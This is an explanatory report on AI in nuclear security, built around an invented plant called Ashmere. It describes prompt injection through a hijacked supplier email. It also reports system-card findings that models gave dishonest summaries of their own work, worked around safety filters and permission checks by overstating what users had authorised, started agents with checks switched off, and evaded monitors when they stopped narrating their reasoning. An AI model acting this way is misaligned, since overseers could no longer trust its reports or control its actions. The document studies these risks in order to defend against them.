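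Resilience helps more against sabotage than against theft. A reactor that shuts down safely can start again, but restoring a computer doesn't bring back stolen plutonium or make a stolen map of the cameras secret again. And if an attack on the alarm program is cover for people climbing the fence, Ashmere has only a minute or two to recover. The October report still calls defence in depth and the graded approach essential. Losses that nobody can undo are a good reason to agree, because a site has to prevent them.

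## What changes when the system is a language model or an AI agent?

Ashmere's alarm program assigns one of a handful of labels to a few seconds of video. A language model takes in almost any kind of text and writes a reply by repeatedly predicting what should come next. The same model can summarise an incident report and search a year of badge records, so a good result on one task is only weak evidence that it will do well on another. An AI agent is a language model that can also take actions through tools and accounts, such as sending an email or issuing a work order.

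### What the experts proposed

The 15 laboratory experts who advised the Office of International Nuclear Security in 2025 disagreed most about language models. Several wanted them to process documents, and one described them as "information assistants" that could summarise incident reports and regulations. Others suggested using them to write exercise scenarios, find procedures, or search logs and emails for signs of an insider. One proposed connecting a model to the plant's equipment so that managers could ask it questions about the whole plant.

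Baweja and colleagues report that another expert saw "no clear use case for LLMs at this point." Several worried about false information in security work, and one warned against models trained by a hostile country or organisation. The experts thought the American office could soon use LLMs for its own training materials, but installing them in partner countries would be much harder.

The proposed uses differ in how much damage a mistake could do:

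| Use | What Ashmere would gain | What one mistake could do |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising incident reports | A manager reads one page instead of fifty | A recurring fault drops out of the summary |
| Finding procedures | A guard gets the right page in seconds | The guard follows an outdated or invented step |
| Writing exercise scenarios | Drills include attacks the staff hadn't imagined | The trainer wastes time on an unrealistic drill |
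| Searching logs and emails | Clues from several systems appear together | An innocent employee comes under suspicion |

Drafting exercise scenarios looks like the best first use of a language model, because a trainer reads each scenario before anyone acts on it. But a realistic scenario describes the site's weaknesses, so it needs as much protection as the plans it draws on.

The sceptic wrote in 2025, and models have become far more capable since. That weakens the objection that they have nothing to offer, but a more capable model can still write a false sentence in a report. PNNL's study on insiders is little help with this risk, because Baweja and colleagues excluded automated incident reports as general administrative work.

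### Sandia's chatbot and its boundary

In May 2024, Sandia National Laboratories became the first site in the US nuclear weapons complex to give its staff a chatbot. According to *SandiaAI chat* (Sandia Lab News, February 2025), Sandia set up a separate copy of the model in its own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud instead of buying an ordinary ChatGPT licence. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI receives the questions or answers, and the model doesn't learn from earlier questions. Staff can therefore enter some kinds of sensitive but unclassified information.

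The developers built the system in 27 working days and then tested it for six months. Sandia's computer security team tried to make it give forbidden answers, such as how to build a dirty bomb. The team found a few ways around its safeguards and reported them to Microsoft. The laboratory also checks any request that the software flags as abuse, and by February 2025 every flag had been a false alarm.

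Sandia's director, Laura McGill, called the chatbot an "isolated, internal" tool, according to Buntz (2025), in *Efficiency first*. It is isolated in that outsiders don't receive the data, but it still runs on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft limits how many questions Sandia can send. A plant that needed answers during an internet outage would have to run a model on its own machines.

Keeping data away from OpenAI also doesn't prevent problems inside the boundary, such as wrong data or users getting information they shouldn't see. Staff have been able to upload their own files since August 2025. Sandia Lab News' *SandiaAI Chat* (2025) reports that by that October, more than 15,200 people had used the chatbot and asked it nearly 4 million questions. One researcher who tested it with uploaded files said he had learned how misleading documents can corrupt a model's answers.

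### How an invented cause enters the record

Language models sometimes make statements that have no basis in the material they were given, which developers call hallucination. One such statement in a security record can do harm long after it is written.

At 2 a.m., a guard at Ashmere types three notes: alarm in zone 4, camera fogged, nothing found. A language model turns them into a full report. The form has a box for the cause, and most earlier reports list an animal there, so the model writes "deer". The shift supervisor sees a fluent report with the right time and place, and approves it.

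A month later, a manager asks the model which cameras tend to fail in fog. The model's answer leaves out the incident in zone 4 because the recorded cause is a deer, so nobody repairs the camera. In spring, the plant retrains its alarm program on the causes in the log, including the deer, even though nobody saw one.

The supervisor missed the mistake partly because the report looked complete. In the guard's own notes, an empty box would have shown that nobody knew the cause.

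Sandia's staff have encountered a milder version of this problem. A human resources specialist used the chatbot to sort more than 400 workshop comments, and it wrongly duplicated several of them under one theme. She caught the error by checking the output, but Mike Vigil, who manages the project, expects many people not to check: "Most people believe what generative AI tells them, and that's bad."

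Newer models make fewer such errors. Anthropic says its Claude Sonnet 5 model hallucinates markedly less than the earlier Sonnet 4.6. The company's June 2026 system card, which reports its tests of a new model, includes a measure closer to record keeping. Claude Fable 5 gave a dishonest summary of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6, according to a digest of the card by the agency Digital Applied (2026).

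The rate for code summaries may not hold for incident reports, so Ashmere would have to compare a sample of its own reports with the guards' notes to find its own rate. Even if that rate were ten times lower, at 0.46%, a plant that files 2,000 reports a year would get about nine false ones, and nothing in the text would distinguish them from the accurate ones.

Ashmere could keep the guard's notes attached to each report, require every statement in the report to cite one of them, and let the model enter "unknown" as a cause. Sandia has been testing a similar approach for answering questions about its internal policies, with each answer linked to the official document. Links make checking quicker, but a person still has to do it.

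### Leaks, and secrets made of harmless pieces

Sensitive text can leave a site when an employee pastes it into a public chatbot. Sandia's private copy removes much of the temptation to do that. A less obvious risk is training data leakage, in which a model reproduces whole passages of its training text. Baweja and colleagues list this among the privacy risks of using AI against insider threats. If Ashmere trained a model on its personnel files, a clerk with no right to see those files might get part of one in answer to an ordinary question.

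The plant can avoid that by not training the model on sensitive files. Instead, when somebody asks a question, the software can search for relevant documents and give the model only those the person may read. This protects each document, but not what a reader could work out from several together.

Suppose a contractor is allowed to read Ashmere's repair requests, delivery schedule and shift calendar, none of which is secret. One request mentions a camera waiting for a part, the schedule shows which gate will be busy that day, and the calendar shows when the guards change over. Together they reveal when and where the site is least well watched, information Ashmere would never have put in a document the contractor could open.

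A patient person could always combine these documents by hand, but would have to know which ones to look for and read hundreds of dull ones, which takes time and may attract attention. A language model can combine them in answer to one question. The expert's idea of a conversation with the whole plant would make this even easier, because the answers would draw on everything at once.

Access rules that check one file at a time won't catch this. Ashmere could limit how many types of record the tool can use to answer one person's questions, and it could treat a summary as more sensitive than any of its sources. Before launch, it could also give a trusted employee a contractor's access and an afternoon to find out what the tool reveals. If the employee can locate the broken camera, the plant should narrow the tool's access or move the repair requests.

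Sharing between organisations raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia-led team develops an end-to-end Generative AI platform* describes a design for a chatbot that lets organisations draw on one another's documents while protecting the sensitive parts. Such a tool must identify sensitive information, which is hardest when the sensitive fact isn't written in any single document.

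### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model follows them. It works because the model receives its user's request and the material as one stretch of text. Developers train models to treat the two differently, but nothing in the text reliably distinguishes a real instruction from a sentence that looks like one.

An attacker who takes over a supplier's email account could send Ashmere a delivery notice with an instruction hidden in it. If the AI assistant that summarises the plant's incoming mail follows the instruction, it might leave a warning out of the summary. If it can also search files and send messages, it might send the attacker a document. The employee who asked for the summary would have done nothing wrong and might see nothing unusual.

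Models have become much better at resisting hidden instructions. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result yet on an outside benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. In coding tasks, attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied. The next version, released in September, was more resistant still, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on its system card.

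A rate of 0.41% is low for an accident but less reassuring against somebody who can keep trying. The testers made 200 attempts in each scenario. If each attempt independently had a 0.41% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 34% of the time, or 88% at the older model's rate. Real attempts aren't independent, since a trick that fails once will often fail again, and 100 strange emails might alert somebody. But Ashmere shouldn't rely on the model refusing every time to protect an important file.

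These rates are also for some of the strongest models available. If a plant runs a smaller model on its own computers to keep its data on site, that model may be easier to deceive. The plant would have to test the model itself, with its own kinds of documents.

### What tools and accounts add

Darío Gil, the US Department of Energy's undersecretary for science, said in December 2026 that the department was already deploying AI agents across its national laboratories and working towards a broader network of them (Dille, 2026, *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*). The agents are meant to speed up science rather than guard nuclear material, but the same tools could handle a security office's paperwork.

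A chatbot that makes a mistake produces a bad sentence, and a person has to act on it before anything happens. An agent can act on its own mistake. How much harm it can do depends mainly on its permissions:

| What Ashmere lets the agent do | Worst likely result of an error or an attack |
|---|---|
| Read repair requests | Somebody learns which cameras are broken |
| Draft work orders for approval | A false order, which the approver may catch |
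| Issue work orders | A technician disconnects a working camera |
| Change badge permissions | An intruder walks through a door |

A harmful action by an agent has much the same result whether the cause is a misunderstanding, a hidden instruction or a flaw in the model. Some combinations of permissions are riskier than the individual permissions suggest. For example, if an agent reads email from outside and can change badge permissions, anyone with the plant's email address might be able to use it to change who can open the doors.

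Permissions limit an agent only if other software enforces them. An agent whose instructions say not to touch the badge system may do so anyway. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the September model sometimes worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks to finish a task, in some cases by overstating what its user had authorised. In less than 0.01% of cases, it started further agents with the permission checks switched off. If Ashmere's agent has no account on the badge system, workarounds like these won't give it access.

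### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves used a company's own AI tool in one of the largest thefts on record. They took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, sets out the company's account of how they did it:

- In June, an engineer who worked on the exchange's wallets downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were.
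- In September, somebody posing as a project director at a company that didn't exist contacted another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several rounds of interviews, he was sent a coding test that contained malicious software.
- On 20 October, they used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
- On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers.

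The attackers emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes. Unauthorised withdrawals continued for nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group. North Korea denies the accusation.

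It isn't clear how much the AI tool contributed to the theft. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop. The later incident report described the AI tool as having played a part in the attack.

The first two steps, the fake job offer and the tampered download, didn't need the AI tool. Both are old methods, and the attackers spent months on them. How much the tool mattered depends on whether the engineer's laptop alone would have got them into the two developers' systems. Attackers this patient might well have found another way in, so the theft is weak evidence that they needed AI to succeed.

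But the case shows that an attacker who takes over an employee's computer may also be able to use the employee's AI tools. At Ashmere, a clerk's laptop might give access only to the clerk's files. If the clerk can also ask an agent with access to the whole site, the laptop becomes far more useful to an attacker. The agent should therefore never be able to do anything for the clerk that the clerk isn't authorized to do alone.

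### Is an agent like an insider?

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argues that companies should treat advanced AI models as insiders even if the models aren't malicious, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. Microsoft sells AI to businesses, so it has an interest in persuading them that they can manage its dangers. The comparison is still worth testing, because nuclear sites have spent decades learning to manage insiders.

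*Least privilege*, which means giving people only the access their job requires, also works well for AI agents and may suit them even better than people. A technician who enters a control room to fix a lamp can see everything else in it, but Ashmere can give an agent access to one file for four minutes and then withdraw it. Nadella wants the access controls kept outside the model so that the model can't change them.

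*Two-person approval* still works with AI agents if the second approver is human. The two-person rule that Electrabel introduced after the Doel sabotage works because a saboteur's colleague is unlikely to join in, but two agents built on the same model may make the same mistake. Nadella says that no model should verify its own work, and warns that using one opaque model to watch another can leave an organisation with "nested black boxes."

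Ashmere should therefore have a person approve what an agent proposes. But if an agent proposes 240 actions a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, approval takes two hours a day and may soon become a formality. Ashmere would do better to require human approval only for actions that affect access, alarms or nuclear material, and to give the agent no control over anything that nobody has time to check.

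*Logging* is easier with agents than with people, because every action passes through a computer. Nadella asks for tamper-proof records that a human can read and that don't rely on the model's own account of what it did. A test of secret sabotage in Anthropic's June system card suggests that monitoring is weaker when it depends on that account. According to Digital Applied, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught every attempt when the model narrated its work, but missed 9.2% when the model stopped. Ashmere should record what the agent did to each file and treat the agent's explanation as a useful extra.

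*The power to stop* also applies to language models and agents. Nadella wants an authorised person to be able to pause or shut down a model at any point in a task. An agent can't physically resist or flee, so cutting off its accounts should stop it, but a person may not be able to do that fast enough. At Binance, five wallets were emptied in the first four minutes, and few people could notice a problem, understand it and find the right switch in that time. Automatic limits, such as a maximum of two badge changes an hour, would give them longer to respond.

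The vetting used for people doesn't work well for AI models. An employer can check an applicant's criminal record, debts and former jobs, and most people can't fake ten years of their lives. A model has no comparable past. The nearest substitute is testing, but a model may behave differently when it detects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's checks of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, signs inside the model linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of the test transcripts, compared with 35% for the previous version. As cheema points out, the 43% figure doesn't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

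Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low, up from very low, because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. An update can also change how a model behaves, so tests of one version are weaker evidence about the next than an employee's past behaviour is about their future behaviour. Fifty employees rarely turn traitor together, but a plant may run fifty copies of the same agent, and a dangerous flaw in one would be present in all of them.

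Deterrence hardly works on an AI agent. Fear of prison or of losing their job stops many people who might otherwise steal nuclear material. An agent has no career or freedom to lose, and a threat in its instructions is only more text. Fear of punishment might still deter a person who wants to hijack the agent, but less so if that person is abroad and hidden behind an employee's account.

Nobody can bribe an agent or threaten its family, and it won't resent a missed promotion, but people can talk it into things. According to the commentary on the September models, one of their relative weaknesses is a readiness to accept claims of authorisation that nobody can verify. An experienced guard who gets a call from a stranger claiming to be the plant manager would hang up and ring the manager's office. Ashmere would have to build that check into the system by making the agent's accounts reject any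 unusual request until the manager confirms it through another channel.

Nadella's essay focuses on containing models rather than making them trustworthy, and doesn't argue that vetting or deterrence would work on them. For a nuclear site, this means an agent should start with less access than a vetted employee in the same job, because it lacks two of the protections that justify trusting the employee.

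## How could AI be misused by insiders and outside attackers?

A vetted employee can misuse an AI tool that works as intended, and an outsider may need only a public chatbot. Neither has to deceive the plant's software or break into it, so better detectors and tighter networks give limited protection.

### Abuse by authorised users

In their checklists, Baweja and colleagues pair each kind of abuse they foresee with a control. They cite no incidents, so the entries are the researchers' judgement of what could go wrong. At Ashmere, the abuses might look like this:

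| Misuse | Example at Ashmere | PNNL's control |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised search | A personnel officer looks up a neighbour's criminal record | Access only for people with a work reason, and a log of every search |
| Harassment through monitoring | A supervisor sets the system to report everything one technician does | Limits on targeting individuals, and independent oversight of how staff use the system |
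| False allegation of impairment | Somebody tampers with a fatigue detector so that it flags a rival | Confirmation by a different method before anyone acts |
| Function creep, the spread of a tool beyond its purpose | Managers use the fatigue cameras to see who takes long lunches | Strict limits on what the system collects and how staff may use it |

AI makes unauthorised searches easier. A personnel officer prying into an employee's life once had to request records from a court, a credit agency and a former employer, any of which might have asked why. Software that links records across databases can show the same information on one screen. A list of employees who are in debt, drinking heavily or angry with the company would also help an outsider recruit one of them, so Ashmere has to protect its monitoring data as carefully as its camera plans.

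PNNL's study also calls for a medical review when impairment is suspected, because an illness or disability can look like drunkenness. A breath test can show within minutes that a guard hasn't been drinking, but there is no equally simple test for tiredness. Ashmere could respond to a fatigue alert by giving the guard a break and sending a replacement, without adding anything to the guard's personnel record. A false alert would then do the guard little harm, and a malicious colleague would have less reason to cause one.

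### Safeguards that failed elsewhere

Public accounts of such abuse at nuclear plants are hard to find, but police forces and intelligence agencies have used comparable tools for years.

The police chief of Sedgwick, a small town in Kansas, used number-plate cameras to follow his former girlfriend. The Wichita Eagle reported in 2024 that he had looked up her car 164 times in about four months, and her new boyfriend's 64 times. The search form had a field for the reason, and he entered false ones, such as a missing child. Recording reasons only helps if someone compares them with real cases, and in a small force that person would normally be the chief.

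A police officer in Evansville, Indiana, used the face recognition app Clearview AI for personal searches and attached real case numbers to them. The case numbers were supposed to prevent this kind of misuse. An audit caught him because he had searched far more often than his work required, and he resigned in 2025.

In 2013, the US National Security Agency's inspector general told a senator of 12 cases of deliberate misuse of its surveillance systems over the previous decade. In one, a member of the military searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access. An audit found the searches four days later. In another, an employee targeted the phone numbers of nine foreign women between about 1998 and 2003. Audits missed this, and it came to light only because one of the women suspected he was listening to her calls and told someone. Both men had legitimate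 access, so access rules couldn't stop them.

Function creep can also be official policy. In 2020, Singapore's government introduced a contact-tracing system for COVID-19 and promised to use the data only for that purpose. In January 2021, a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations under their existing powers. Parliament then passed a law restricting police use to serious crimes.

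Logs are therefore useful only if an independent person checks them. If an auditor from outside Ashmere's security department checked a random 5% of searches against work orders, somebody who made one improper search would have a 95% chance of going undetected. That chance would fall to about 8% for somebody who made 50, and to almost zero for somebody who made 228, like the Kansas chief. The auditor would also have to check that the person was working on the case they cited, because searches that cited real case numbers, like those in Evansville, would otherwise pass.

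The more strictly Ashmere limits how its data is used, the less AI can help it detect insiders. Baweja and colleagues want plants to use material accounting data only for accounting and to keep it away from systems that evaluate staff. Yet they also present AI's ability to find patterns across several systems as one of its main advantages against insiders.

One compromise would be to keep the data separate until something specific happens, such as a shortage in one store. An investigator could then get approval from outside the security department to compare the accounts with badge records for the relevant days. This would miss some gradual thefts that only constant comparison would reveal, but it would stop supervisors from browsing through their colleagues' records.

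### Three phases of an outside attack

Outsiders don't have access to Ashmere's monitoring tools, but they can use general-purpose AI models. In July and October 2025, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation held two online meetings of AI developers and nuclear security experts about how such models might help somebody steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, divide an attack into three phases:

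- *target selection*, in which the attackers decide which facility to attack;
- *planning and skill building*, in which they develop a detailed plan and acquire the skills it requires;
- *execution*, in which they carry out the plan.

The participants generally agreed that AI would help attackers most with choosing a target and planning the attack, which depend heavily on gathering and analysing information. The civil nuclear industry makes a lot of information public, partly so that regulators, courts and neighbours can scrutinise it. Most attackers would once have struggled to make sense of this much technical material, but a language model can process it quickly. AI could also assist during the attack, mainly in attacking computers, but at the most dangerous facilities someone would probably still have to get inside.

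Some participants pointed out that software could already sift through large amounts of data before the latest models appeared, so Case Lackner and Kara leave open how much the newest models add.

They expect AI to help attackers find a weak target more than to give them new ways to attack. Finding weak targets could still matter a great deal. Suppose ten stores hold equally dangerous material, and an attack has a 1% chance of success at each of nine stores and a 21% chance at the tenth. Attackers who choose at random succeed 3% of the time on average, while attackers who can identify the weakest store succeed 21% of the time. Their chance of success is seven times as high, even though they are no more skilled and no site has lowered its defences. A government facing such attackers would gain most by improving the tenth store.

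### New threats or faster old ones?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, says in its *Research Update* (2026) that AI may accelerate existing threats more than it creates new ones. It argues that nuclear security has physical barriers and mature protections that biosecurity and cybersecurity lack. Because an attacker's main obstacle is getting nuclear material, the forum suggests that testing and strengthening facilities may be more useful than focusing on what AI models can do.

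This isn't independent support for the Vienna report, because the forum funded and helped organise the same meetings. The conclusion is also convenient for AI companies, since it leaves much of the work to others. But the argument about material doesn't depend on who makes it. Specialists considered access to material the main obstacle long before chatbots existed, and an attacker with a model's advice would still need to obtain plutonium.

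The security company Dragos reaches a similar conclusion about computer attacks in a paper on the UK nuclear regulator's website. It expects AI to help attackers improve existing techniques, develop new capabilities faster and disrupt operational technology with less skill. Dragos sells security for industrial equipment, so its commercial interest is the opposite of the forum members'.

AI can do serious damage even if it only helps attackers do what others can already do. US nuclear power plants must already be able to withstand an attack by a trained armed force, possibly helped by an insider. If AI enabled a weaker group to plan as well as that force, its attack would be no stronger than the one the plants prepare for, but more groups might attempt one. If the odds of success stayed the same, five times as many attempts would lead to five times as many successes on average. The graded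 approach also allows some sites to prepare for weaker attackers, and those sites could face a stronger attack than they planned for.

### AI-enabled targeting of staff

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, is more worried about the people who do nuclear security work. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 32 experts, mainly about nuclear weapons and their command. It describes how phones, apps and data brokers expose details of employees' lives. Attackers could use AI to sort a large workforce by weakness or interest and send each person tailored messages that deceive, harass, blackmail or distract them. The messages might arrive on private accounts that the employer can't see.

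Employers screen applicants for poor judgement, doubtful loyalty and secrets that expose them to blackmail. Shaw and colleagues argue that this vetting treats a person's vulnerability as independent of anything an adversary does. An attacker who studies an employee for months would undermine that assumption, because they may find or create a weakness that no background check could have found.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The study summarises a range of opinions, not a consensus. It cites 2015 research as evidence that a computer model can predict people's behaviour better than their spouses can, using as few as 500 social media actions. As its title indicates, that research was about judging personality, and judging someone's personality correctly is much easier than persuading them to help a thief. Another example is a Ukrainian missile strike that killed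 89 Russian soldiers, whose phones had revealed their position, according to Russia's government. The strike shows how dangerous leaked location data can be, but it didn't involve persuading the soldiers to do anything.

The October 2026 theft from Binance is a closer comparison. Binance says the thieves got in partly by conducting fake job interviews with one of its engineers, which required only patience. AI would increase this threat if it let the same number of people run hundreds of such conversations at once.

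Some invented figures show how that could change the risk. Say that one Ashmere employee in 1,000 would fall for a tailored approach and one in ten would report it:

| Staff approached | Chance that at least one falls for it | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 100 | About 10% | 10 |
| 2,000 | About 86% | 200 |

Attackers who approached every employee would probably find someone willing to help, but they would also produce about 200 warnings. Those warnings would help only if they arrived early enough and reached someone who could see the pattern. Ashmere would need one well-known place for employees to report strange job offers, friend requests and threats, including those received on private accounts. If Ashmere monitored the private accounts itself, it would greatly expand workplace surveillance. Monitoring could also backfire, because employees who have seen a supervisor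 use monitoring data against a colleague may not want to tell the security office that a stranger has contacted them about their debts.

### Which barriers does information lower?

AI's help is uneven across the obstacles that an attacker faces:

| Obstacle | What AI could make easier | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Studying large amounts of public information | Information the site has kept secret |
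| Making a plan | Work that once required several specialists | Uncertainty about what the site has changed |
| Recruiting an insider | Finding and contacting many employees | Employees' honesty, watchful colleagues and two-person rules |
| Breaking into computers | Finding and exploiting known flaws | Isolated systems and one-way links |
| Getting past guards and barriers | Little directly | Locks, walls and an armed response |
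| Removing nuclear material | Little directly | Controlled access, material accounts and the danger of handling it |

The physical obstacles are a good reason to doubt that a chatbot could turn an untrained person into a successful nuclear thief, but how well they work also depends on what an attacker knows. Ashmere's guards normally arrive with 80 seconds to spare. An attacker who can predict when the operators will be overloaded may use up that time without better tools or more people.

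Physical barriers also offer less protection against insiders, who can open locked doors with a badge, so the forum's confidence in barriers is best justified for an outsider who acts alone. Because insiders have played a part in past nuclear thefts, AI that made recruiting them easier would matter more than AI that wrote better plans. The forum mentions that AI could help attackers find and exploit potential insiders.

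### No direct trial, and one from biology

Neither the Vienna report nor the Frontier Model Forum's update cites a controlled trial of how much AI helps attackers in nuclear security, and no such trial appears to have been published. One reason is that facilities keep their protections secret, which the forum says makes it hard for AI companies to design realistic tests. It proposes developing tests that use no classified information. Some of these tests could use an invented plant. Experts could rate plans that people produced with and without AI, without being told which plans involved AI.

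The nearest substitute is a biology trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks relevant to making a virus. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

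The result is some evidence that good written advice doesn't quickly give novices practical skills. This is relevant to carrying out an attack, when people have to do difficult physical work under pressure. It is much less relevant to choosing a target or making a plan, where the Vienna experts expect AI to help most, because the participants were given a task and didn't have to find a weak point in anyone's defences. The trial also didn't involve experienced attackers, who may be better at spotting and using good advice.

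The trial doesn't rule out that AI gives useful help, even to novices in a laboratory. The completion rates correspond to four people with AI and five without it, so a trial of this size would probably have missed a doubling in the success rate. Combining results from the individual tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

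### What British officials expect

Officials make firmer predictions about cyberattacks. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its November 2026 annual review, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally. But the agency considers it "highly likely" that AI will let them work faster, hit more targets and waste less effort.

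The agency also considers it highly likely that criminals or states will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to The IT Nerd (2026), in *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028*. Ransomware locks a victim's data or systems until the victim pays. The agency believes China is probably the best equipped to carry out AI-powered attacks on infrastructure, according to *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (The Straits Times, 2026).

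In a June 2026 speech hosted by the research institute RUSI, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, described AI-assisted attacks on known flaws in old infrastructure technology as "highly likely", according to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*. RUSI's summary of the speech, in *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, uses "likely" instead. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80% to 90%, while "likely" would mean only about 55% to 75%.

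These predictions cover attackers' use of AI against critical infrastructure as a whole, so they don't give the probability that an attack will succeed or that a nuclear plant will be attacked. The review recorded 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026. Most successful attacks still exploited familiar weaknesses such as missing updates, stolen passwords and deceived employees. In *Cyber chief*, a press release about the review, NCSC blames years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed to AI that can find old flaws.

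In May 2025, the NCSC judged that the growing use of AI in infrastructure "almost certainly" gives adversaries a larger attack surface.

The *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of the UK government's assessment of the most serious risks to the country. Defence Online (2026) reports that the government added seven risks to this edition, at a time when AI was making cyberattacks more sophisticated and widespread. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the new cyber scenarios include attacks on digital infrastructure, water systems and police systems.

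Earlier editions of the register covered nuclear plants. The Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* describes a computer attack that forces a nuclear power station into a controlled shutdown, with a temporary loss of electricity. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reports that the register mentioned no radioactive contamination from such an attack. It mentioned contamination beyond the site from a conventional attack only in an "extremely unlikely" worst case. In its entry on such attacks, the Cabinet Office notes that the regulator requires nuclear power sites to show they can defeat very advanced ones.

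The register therefore supports the forum's view that physical protection limits the worst outcomes, at least when attackers use only computers. But the Vienna participants warned that AI-assisted hacking could also support a physical attack, and a shutdown scenario doesn't measure that danger.

### Who has to act

Case Lackner and Kara conclude that AI developers and the nuclear community share the responsibility, but that most of it will fall on the nuclear community. Developers can train their models to refuse to piece together sensitive details about a facility, but they can't anticipate every misuse, because facilities differ widely and keep their weaknesses secret. Users can also remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which anybody can download and modify.

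The forum is less sure who should act, and mentions both safeguards in the models and limits on the public information available to the models. The Vienna conclusion is more convincing for open-weight models, because if one capable model without safeguards is available, a facility has to assume that an attacker has it. Safeguards in other models are still worthwhile, because they can stop less determined people and may alert a company to a suspicious user.

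Case Lackner and Kara recommend that regulators and operators protect computers, buildings and safety systems as a whole and reconsider how they manage data. They also recommend preparing for attackers who impersonate suppliers or use AI to recruit staff. Finally, they propose regular informal meetings where AI and nuclear security experts can share sensitive information without attribution, because few people understand both fields.

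Ashmere could stop releasing some details, but it couldn't recall copies that people have already saved. If an old document reveals a weakness, the plant has to fix the weakness. Before releasing a new document, it could ask a reviewer to consider what the document would reveal when combined with everything already public. The reviewer should not be able to withhold information just because it is embarrassing, since neighbours and journalists use these documents to find out whether the plant is safe.

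## Do the same risks arise in nuclear warning and command?

A missile warning system works like Ashmere's fence sensors and operators, but on a global scale. Satellites and radars detect something that could be a missile, software tracks it, and officers judge whether it is an attack. They pass their assessment to whoever can order a response. In the United States, only the president can. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives roughly 15 to 30 minutes as the time for checking a warning and choosing a response. Weapons that manoeuvre around sensors could cut that to less than ten minutes.

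### Advice and release

Most of the AI under discussion would sort sensor data, summarise intelligence or suggest options, and a person would still decide. A system that could release a weapon without a person's order would be far more dangerous. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes how states have for decades automated parts of their nuclear operations, including early warning and missile targeting, using software with hand-written rules.

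In November 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping of China and Joe Biden of the US agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US defence act for 2025 also calls for a human in the loop. According to Futurism, a senior Trump administration official has since told Politico that the administration supports human control. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) proposes extending the agreement to all nuclear-armed states or, failing that, asking their leaders to make individual statements.

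These promises cover the release of weapons but not most uses of AI for advice. They are also vague. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that states have no shared definition of "human control" or "human-in-the-loop". The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* points out that states may also have no way to verify one another's promises.

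AI Frontiers argues that no leader would hand a machine the most important decision of their life, and that this made it easy for Xi and Biden to agree. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Published requests might not reveal a secret project, though. Horowitz and colleagues expect a state to accept riskier automation if it fears that a first strike would destroy its ability to retaliate. A weaker nuclear power might therefore be more tempted than the United States or China.

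### How a summary can shape the decision

The leader of Corland, an invented nuclear-armed state, has 20 minutes between the first detection and the last chance to respond. If officers need seven minutes to check the sensors and prepare a briefing, the leader has 13 left. A program that does this work in one minute leaves 19, enough to ask for a second opinion.

If an enemy then deployed a weapon that cut the total to eight minutes, the officers' briefing would leave the leader one minute, while the program's would leave seven. Corland would come to depend on the program, because checking its work by hand would take nearly all of the eight minutes.

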